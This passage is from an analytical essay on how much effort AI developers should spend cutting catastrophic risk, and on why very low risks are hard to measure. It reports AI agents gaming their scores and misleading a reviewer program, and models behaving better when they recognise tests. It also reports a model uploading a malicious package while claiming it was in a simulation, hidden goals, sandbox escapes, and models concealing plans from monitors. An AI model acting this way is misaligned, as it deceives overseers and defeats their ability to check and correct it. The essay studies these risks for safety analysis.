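If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently removing a tenth of it is worth 0.56 centuries, removing nine-tenths is worth 45, and removing 99% is worth 495. Each halving of the risk is worth twice as much as the one before, which can completely offset the growing effort needed to reduce it. On the power-law curve with a = 1, where each halving takes twice as much effort as the last, every unit of effort is worth the same. On the exponential curve, each unit is worth more than the last. If that curve has a floor, returns rise until the remaining removable risk is as small as the floor, and then diminish.

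But no developer can promise a permanent cut in risk. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today would still be lowering the risk millions of years from now, and eliminating all risk for N centuries is worth only as much as N centuries. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cuts that last any number of years. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

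In one of his examples, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the yearly risk of extinction is about 0.22% for the first century (a one-in-five chance in total) and 0.01% after that. His formula implies that halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 29 years of life at today's level, and halving it for 50 years is worth about 290. A training method that makes all of a developer's later models safer could therefore be worth many times as much as a patch to a model it will retire next year, even if both remove the same amount of risk this year.

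### Whether the danger is temporary

A constant risk is a strong assumption. People who think the risk is high now often expect it to fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterward, and let V_safe be the value of the future once the danger has passed. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

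f v [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f r (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_safe.

The first part can never exceed one century, so any very large value must come from the second. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterward, a 10% relative cut is worth 16 centuries. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160, but its table and formula give that figure only for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries.

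If the danger lasts only for this century, each percentage point of risk removed is worth the same, because surviving always leads to the same safe future. So if each extra unit of effort removes less risk than the one before, it also does less good. If two centuries are dangerous, reducing the risk in one makes reducing the risk in the other more valuable. With a 20% risk in each, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving both. Eliminating the first risk raises that chance by 16 percentage points, and then eliminating the second raises it by 20.

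Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. He finds the appeal to humanity's growing wisdom too vague. He also questions Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk toward zero, because the model treats consumption as the source of risks that come mainly from new technology. Settling other planets would not help much either, Harris explains in a summary of the paper, because it offers little protection against misaligned AI.

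But the paper doesn't consider that AI itself might end the danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. Some readers of the summary objected that this possibility is the main reason anyone believes in a time of perils. Another reader defended the omission, arguing that the idea of AI fixing everything forever is itself unproven, and that the paper had usefully shown how much depends on the danger being temporary.

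*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that AI may be a step risk rather than one that recurs every century, and that nobody knows the annual risk of extinction. At 0.1% a year, the figure in a well-known British review of climate economics, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate may be right.

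This reply seems correct. The value of the future is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the risk per century, so even a small chance that r is very low dominates the average. A 5% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% per century after this one adds about 500 centuries to the value of surviving, whereas a constant risk of 20% makes the whole future worth four centuries. The 5% is a guess, described in the reply as a subjective judgment. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that advanced technology might create immense value in a short time, even if humanity did not survive long afterward.

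Given these replies, there is again a case for using a very large loss in the stopping rule. This doesn't mean that returns rise, because a larger loss increases the value of removing the first percentage point of risk as well as the last. Returns rise only if the developer's work also lowers later risks.

### A different kind of safeguard

A developer whose safeguards have reached a floor can sometimes get below it by adding a different kind of safeguard. In the earlier example, each layer missed 10% of harmful requests, and a tenth of those misses had a shared cause. Two layers let through 1.81% of harmful requests, and a third of the same kind lowers this to 1.07%. A third layer that also misses 10%, but without the shared weakness, would instead lower it to 0.18%.

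The difference is larger if the developer has already added the third layer. A fourth layer of the same kind removes less than 0.07 percentage points, while one of a different kind removes 0.97. That is more than the 0.74 that the third layer removed, so returns have increased.

The new layer can be weak and still do as well as another copy. It needs to catch only 41% of the requests that reach it as a third layer, and just over 6% as a fourth. A developer that compared safeguards by their individual test scores would reject such a layer, though it might be the better choice.

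None of this holds if the new layer shares some of the old weakness. If it misses half the requests that exploit the shared fault and a tenth of the others, the three layers together let through 0.58%, about three times as much as the developer expected. Safeguards that look different can easily share a weakness, for instance because their designers used the same training data or imagined the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is encouraging, since its errors differed from those of the other classifiers despite similar training data. But it took new research to build, so the next dissimilar layer may cost far more than a copy of an existing one.

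### Automated safety research

Returns can also rise because safety work starts to take less effort. Anthropic has tested how much of this work AI agents can do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) reported that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour using it to train a small open model, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results.

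The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. It combined three to five public tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the result on all of them. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

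According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not known about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. Humans had proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

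The comparison favors the agents because the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' method was the best of about 150. For three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine.

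An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours each would cost $960, while eight hours of a human's time costs $1,200. A developer therefore gets some 150 tested methods for about the price of one untested idea from a human, plus the cost of the computing power for training.

If all safety work became ten times cheaper, developers should aim for a lower risk and could still spend less. In the earlier example where each $1 billion halved the risk, cutting the cost of each halving to $100 million would lower the best amount to spend from $14.5 billion to about $1.8 billion, and the final risk would be a tenth as high. On the slower curve, the same fall in price would lower the best amount to spend from $181 billion to $57 billion, and the final risk would be about a third as high.

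So far, automation has reduced the effort needed only for problems that researchers can already measure. The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revised title narrowed this to "well-characterized" failures. Rare or newly discovered failures may have no benchmark, and without one the agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. The failures that are hard to measure or slow to test are also the most likely to make up the last part of the risk. The study is good evidence that the early part will take little effort to remove, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

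A second experiment was closer to a frontier developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten problems at once in a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the same automated auditing tool both guided the search and scored the result, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

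The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the program that checked for cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as did the agents, so a weakness in that model could affect both the research and the check on it. The agents' ideas also lacked variety, and 98% of their methods for addressing sycophancy used the same basic technique. Cheap research of this kind could give a developer many fixes that all fail together.

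### Costly safeguards for a few tasks

A safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive can be practical even for a company with competitors, if the company uses it on few tasks. Using it on one task in 1,000 raises total costs by about 10%. If those tasks carry 95% of the risk, and the safeguard removes 99% of the risk from each, the total risk falls by about 94%.

Some candidates are fairly obvious, such as training and releasing a new frontier model, or moving a large company's main database. A developer can also arrange its work so that dangerous steps pass through only a few points, much as a company gives a handful of employees direct access to its bank account and makes everyone else send a request. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers rely on the same idea.

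The savings depend on how well the developer can identify the dangerous tasks. In the example, the tasks it missed carried 5% of the original risk and now account for most of the remaining risk. Improving the expensive safeguard would do almost nothing about them. If the developer also wrongly selects 1% of ordinary tasks, its total costs more than double.

Choosing where to apply the strongest safeguards may also be hardest when a model is trying to cause harm, because the model would have a reason to do it during a task that looked ordinary. OpenAI misjudged where its strongest safeguards belonged when it relied on the sandbox alone in July.

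### Breakthroughs and new capabilities

Some research removes no risk until it is finished. People can already prepare for an asteroid impact by storing food, but full protection would require a system that could deflect a large asteroid, and an unfinished one would protect nobody. A reliable test for whether a model is hiding its goals might be similar, because a developer could not safely rely on an early version.

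Suppose such a project takes ten months and has a 50% chance of removing 5 percentage points of risk. The expected reduction averages 0.25 points a month, though the first nine months remove nothing. After five months, if the odds have not changed, the expected reduction is 0.5 points per remaining month, and after nine months it is 2.5. A developer that stopped whenever the previous month had brought no reduction would never finish such a project, even though the expected reduction per remaining month grows as the work goes on.

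The completion date may keep slipping. If the team estimated ten months at the start and still needs ten after working for five, the return on continuing is no better than it was at the start, and the estimate could stay at ten months for years. The models may also change so much in the meantime that the finished method no longer works.

New capabilities can also raise the returns to safety work by creating new dangers that still have easy fixes. Suppose the developer with a 0.1% risk gives its model free access to the internet, which adds a risk of 2%, and a month of work halves the new risk. That month removes one percentage point, 20 times as much as in the opening example, but only because the developer added the new risk.

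Chen and colleagues describe one way the returns to safety work could rise again without anyone noticing. A failure may be too minor in today's models for anyone to build a test for it, then become dangerous in a more capable successor. A developer that cut its safety staff when returns flattened would then need them again at short notice. Returns would not rise again if existing safeguards also covered the new capability. They also would not rise if the new problem were hard from the start, because the developer would face more risk without having any easy fixes.

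### The doomed climber

Safety effort can also increase the danger. For example, *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and others who worry about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because people would probably use the technology for mining or war, and those uses would be more likely to send an asteroid toward Earth than away from it.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that the same may be true of AI safety work in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would mean she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

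The argument against making AI safer has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures mean that AI will, on average, be more powerful when it first fails. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not make AI safer.

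The three philosophers present this as a puzzle because premises that are hard to reject lead to an implausible conclusion. They do not extend it to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, since clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues reply to the optimistic objection that failure is not certain. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. They also doubt that AI's help with safety would be enough, because even if it kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

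These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns, but they do not make failure certain. If the hazard of such a failure halved every decade, as in the earlier example, the failure would probably never happen. Nobody knows whether the hazard will fall that fast, but the argument holds only if it doesn't. If failure is highly likely but not certain, we have to weigh the benefit of avoiding it altogether against the harm of a later failure.

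Another reply is that the severity of the first failure is a poor guide to the total harm. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are certain, but reply that nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe, and that a small disaster might make a larger one less likely by frightening people into taking precautions.

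The disagreement is then about how much a small disaster would reduce the risk of extinction. Counting only deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, a failure that kills 10,000 would be worth allowing if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 800,000. But by the same count, a safeguard that prevents the small failure is better if it makes extinction even slightly less likely overall. A tiny effect on the chance of extinction, in either direction, therefore decides whether to use the safeguard, and the four premises do not establish the direction for any particular safeguard.

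People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. OpenAI's two escapes caused no deaths but led the company to train its most advanced models offline. The kind of monitoring that caught the second escape prevents the harm while preserving most of the warning. A filter can make a later failure worse if it silently blocks a model's bad answers while the developer goes on building stronger models with the same fault. The developer could avoid this by recording what the filter blocks and looking for the cause.

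Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, like someone putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that such measures may also delay failures, or make both very early and very late ones more common, and that late failures would do far more harm than early ones would prevent. They allow an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she fell. Many restrictions on AI systems seem more like handles than chalk. A model without internet access, for example, has fewer ways both to start a disaster and to make one worse.

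### Safeguards that invite more risk

A more ordinary concern is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up progress toward dangerous systems. Customers may also trust it with more important work, and developers may release it sooner.

People may use a system more as it becomes safer, and the effect on total risk depends on how strongly they respond. Let q be the risk per use and u the number of uses, so that the total risk is about qu. Suppose u is proportional to q^(−ε), where a larger ε means a stronger response. The total risk is then proportional to q^(1−ε). Halving the risk per use lowers the total by only 29% if ε is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if ε is 1, and raises it by 41% if ε is 1.5.

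No one seems to have measured ε for frontier AI. A developer that always releases as much as a fixed tolerance for risk allows has an ε of 1. Its safety work makes the product more useful but doesn't make the world safer, which is the benefit the developer would claim. The same response can happen inside a company, as when OpenAI went without other safeguards because it was confident in its sandbox.

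The effect is weaker for measures that limit use, such as delaying a release or keeping a model offline. It can also be weaker when something other than safety limits use, such as a chip shortage. If customers already use all of a developer's computing power, making the model safer cannot increase its use much until the developer gets more chips.

People respond to how safe a system seems, however, and their response can outweigh the real gain in safety if that gain is smaller than it seems. Suppose a developer goes from one safeguard to three and believes this has cut the share of harmful requests that get through from 10% to 0.1%, but a fault the safeguards share has kept the true figure at 1.07%. If the developer then expands use fiftyfold, it will expect the number of successful harmful requests to fall by half, but the number will rise more than fivefold.

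## Measuring a risk that is close to zero

That developer went wrong by acting on a figure it had calculated but never checked. The same mistake can make a developer miss any stopping point it sets. Suppose a developer plans to stop when its risk reaches 0.1%, but its estimates can be ten times too high or too low. It may stop when the actual risk is anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. At 1%, it leaves ten times as much risk as it intended and doesn't notice, because its own estimate is 0.1%.

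### How many clean trials a claim needs

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean trials, we can say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n.

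Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a claim of at most one failure in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same claim needs about 4.7 million trials in total. If the developer then fixes the fault, the system has changed and the old trials no longer fully count.

The rule is of little use for catastrophes. The 0.1% in the opening example is the risk of a single release, so confirming it would take 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. At the same level of confidence, four years without an AI catastrophe only rule out a constant yearly risk above about 53%. Developers therefore have to test for smaller failures that might lead to a catastrophe, and use the results to argue how likely a catastrophe is.

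Engineers faced the same limit when computers began to fly airliners. The usual safety target is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer running nonstop, or 34 years for ten thousand.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether there was a way around this. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. If every failure rate seems equally likely at first, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m are also clean is

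(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

A system that has passed a million trials therefore has only about an even chance of passing another million. If customers gave it a billion tasks a year, as in the earlier example, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the year without a failure.

Starting with no opinion is pessimistic, because it treats a failure rate near 50% as equally likely as one near zero before any testing. Someone with good reasons to trust the system can expect a much lower failure rate, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons and very little from the tests.

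Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered using two redundant programs. If each failed once in about 30,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in a billion hours, and a developer could test each program in about ten years. But the developer would also have to show that the failures were independent, which takes about as much testing as showing that a single program meets the billion-hour target. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

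A program can be that reliable, but nobody can establish this by testing the program before it flies. Neither paper implies that such software is unsafe.

### Why tests of an AI model show even less

Trials of an AI model are rarely independent. Testers often take one prompt and reword it many times, and a model that handles the first version will probably handle most of the others. As a rough guide, if trials come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth about

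n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three million trials made from 3,000 prompts, each reworded 1,000 times, are worth only about 30,000 if the correlation is 0.1. They would support a claim of one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than one in a million.

The trials may also leave out some of the ways people will use the model. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind that nobody thought to test, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 such uses. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, however many trials the developer runs without a failure on the other 99%. For example, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may fail by the fifth. According to the same article, even the order of the options in a multiple-choice test can change the result.

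More realistic tests take time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes outside testers who now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and can make only a limited number of requests. One company wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build the test responsibly, it would have had to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with hostile governments.

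Unlike aircraft software, an AI model can learn to recognize when it is being tested and behave differently, so good test results may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being watched. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks it takes to be real, and never in tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of one in 100,000. A successor that misbehaves just as often in tasks it takes to be real, but recognizes 99.9% of tests, will appear ten times safer.

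Models could already distinguish tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive or secretly disobey its users. The rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and when the researchers removed these remarks from its written reasoning, it misbehaved more. Some of the improvement therefore probably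 came from the model recognizing the tests, though the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

A model can also mistake reality for a test, or claim to. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and that the model acted in a way consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. So what a model writes about whether it is in a test does not reliably predict what it will do.

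### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can sometimes estimate how likely a rare failure is before seeing one. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe one method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one. For a specific answer, researchers can calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if it is too small to show up in ordinary sampling. They then use the worst prompts in a small test to estimate how the highest probability grows as more prompts are tested, and extend that trend to the number of prompts customers will send.

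Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. A tester who sent each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent, and in the method's basic model each further hundredfold increase halves it again. The worst of a million prompts would therefore have a 1% chance, and the worst of 100 million a 10% chance.

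The forecast depends heavily on a few extreme prompts. If the typical value for the worst of 100 prompts is 10⁻⁷, the forecasts fall by about half, to 0.5% and 5%. In Anthropic's own tests, most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the risk that researchers later measured on a larger set of prompts. That is good for an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, but a developer deciding between 0.1% and 0.05% needs a much smaller error.

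Searching for dangerous inputs may work better than extending a trend. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small models whose rare outputs they could count by brute force. The best methods searched for inputs likely to produce the output, then adjusted the estimate for how much the search had favored those inputs. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did worse, though both kinds did better than ordinary sampling.

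All these methods can make a known failure much easier to measure, but they give little help with a failure that nobody has thought of, because someone has to name the harmful output first. They also assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test. That assumption fails when an attacker searches for the worst prompt. It also fails when a model has a hidden trigger, because the model may behave perfectly on every prompt that lacks the trigger, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

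### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since no test can establish a very low risk of catastrophe, a developer has to rely on an argument, and the argument may be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

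P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is actually 1%. That possibility adds 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, to the risk. The total is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the argument's own estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

If the developer then made its system so safe that the risk estimated in the argument fell to one in a billion, the total risk would fall by only 1%. Halving the chance that the argument was wrong would cut the total by half. Adding a second argument that also had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the first, would reduce the total to about two in a million, because both arguments would be wrong only once in 10,000 times.

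Checking a safety argument reduces risk only if the developer acts on what the check finds. Suppose the argument behind the 0.1% in the opening example has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.59%. If the extra month of work halves the risk only where the argument is sound, it removes 0.045 percentage points. Spending that month on a review that caught half of any mistakes, and fixing them, would remove about 0.245 points, over five times as much.

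Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their estimate was too low because they had assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The mismatched units in Jones's estimate of AI safety spending are a calculation error.

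A safety argument can also fail because a safeguard does not cover everything the developer thinks it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover its contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The added risk may have been slight, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and the company knows more about them. But improving the classifiers would not have reduced that risk, while checking which traffic they covered could have revealed the gap.

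One objection is that nobody knows the chance that a safety argument is wrong, or the risk if it is, so a critic can reject any argument by choosing large enough numbers. The risk if the argument is wrong, P(X | not A), should be the risk one would believe in without the argument, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. For the accelerator, that risk was tiny anyway, because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Frontier AI has no such record, and people who reject a developer's argument disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how large the risk is.

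This limits what OpenAI's safety cases can do. Dividing a safety case into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, makes mistakes easier to find and can support a low estimate of risk with far fewer tests. If a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of one in 100 given the steps before it, the chance of all three is one in a million, and about 300 trials without a failure can bound the probability of each step. But these 900 trials can replace the three million needed to test the whole sequence directly only if the developer tests each step under the conditions the earlier steps would create. A model that can fool one monitor may be much more likely than usual to fool the next. OpenAI's doubt that its safety cases could match those for aviation seems reasonable, particularly since testing has not solved the problem for aviation either.

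### What Anthropic and its reviewers conclude

Anthropic has published the longest series of arguments of this kind, and it states its conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered the risk that the company's models would act against its wishes in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called that risk very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave almost the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. It had seen earlier versions of the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hide what they were doing.

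In August the rating rose to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The company had become less sure of its argument, but had not measured a higher failure rate. By Ord and colleagues' formula, being less sure of the argument is a good reason to raise the estimate.

Its tests had also become less informative. The August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe only while the developer has tests that the model still fails.

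Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its misalignment rating with eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks used to monitor them. Several other claims depend on this one, because the fact that nobody has seen a serious fault is good evidence that none exists only if a model could not hide it. If the first claim is wrong, the others could fail with it. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more claims that rely on the first would do little to reduce the risk of it. The report's list of limitations begins with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and includes the possibility that they recognize tests more often than it believes.

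METR, which reviews these reports from outside, has generally accepted the conclusions more readily than the reasoning. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence that failures are not frequent, but it does little to rule out rare ones. METR's main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognize tests might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. METR also noted some misbehavior that the assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) found that another part of Anthropic's February report, on the danger of AI automating research, did not adequately support its "very low" rating.

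In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument on METR's behalf. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, because a reviewer can think an argument is weak and still consider the models too limited to cause a catastrophe. But the reader is then relying on the reviewer's general judgment, and the detailed argument adds less assurance than a reader might expect from its length.

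The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with no other evidence can find gaps in the reasoning but is unlikely to discover that a safeguard was switched off. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the public August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated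 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic gave METR more access but did not extend it to everyone else. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so other experts might have reached different conclusions.

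### From "low" to 20 percent a year

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research expects AI companies to impose a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. He appears to disagree enormously with Anthropic, but it is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic's report uses the word "low" instead of a number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later found that his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Similarly, one reader of Anthropic's report might take "low" to mean 0.01% and another 3%, and they would reach very different conclusions when they applied the stopping rule.

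The two estimates also describe different things. Anthropic rated its own models as of July 2026, with its safeguards in place. Shlegeris forecasts what the industry will do as it develops catastrophically dangerous systems. If the yearly risk were 0.1% now and doubled with each new generation of models, it would pass 10% after seven generations, and both estimates could be right. The developer in the opening example would then be near the last part of its risk only briefly.

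Part of the disagreement is probably real, though. Shlegeris, who expects to distrust company risk assessments, also warns that companies may be trying to satisfy regulators, employees or outside assessors who have their own priorities. A company under that pressure will favor the safety measures that are easiest to justify to its audience. No test supports Shlegeris's own figure either. METR's reviews give some support to each side, because its evaluators have repeatedly found weak points in Anthropic's arguments but still agreed that the risk from current models was low.

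Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a very slow way to learn how large the risk is. The chance of a year without one is 99.9% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 80% if it is 20%. Someone who first thought these two risk levels equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance after one year without a catastrophe.

Counting near misses would be faster. Suppose there were 100 serious incidents for every catastrophe, such as a model disabling its monitoring and acting unnoticed for a week. At a 20% yearly risk we would expect about 20 of these incidents a year, and at 0.1% about one every ten years. One year's count would almost settle which estimate is right, if companies had to report every incident and both sides had agreed beforehand on what would count. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step in this direction, because it assessed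 the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

But the ratio of 100 to one is a guess, and it could be much lower for the danger that worries Shlegeris most. A model that is planning a takeover has a reason to avoid small incidents until it expects to succeed. A year without small incidents is therefore reassuring only if models cannot hide such plans, so the disagreement again depends on Anthropic's first claim.

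Researchers can test that claim more directly by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking investigators who don't know the goal to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four teams succeeded, and the fourth had much less access to the model and its training data. Three successes out of three with full access are encouraging but consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 such investigations without a miss, on models whose goals arose in different ways. A developer could test its monitoring similarly by planting sabotage attempts in its agents' ordinary work and counting how many the monitors miss.

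Such tests would take far less effort than three million trials, and could change minds on either side. If investigators missed a tenth of the hidden goals, Anthropic would have a strong reason to raise its rating again. If they found all 300, Shlegeris would have less reason to distrust a low estimate. He could still object that goals planted by researchers may be easier to find than goals a capable model has learned to conceal.

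## Whose risk the next unit of effort should reduce

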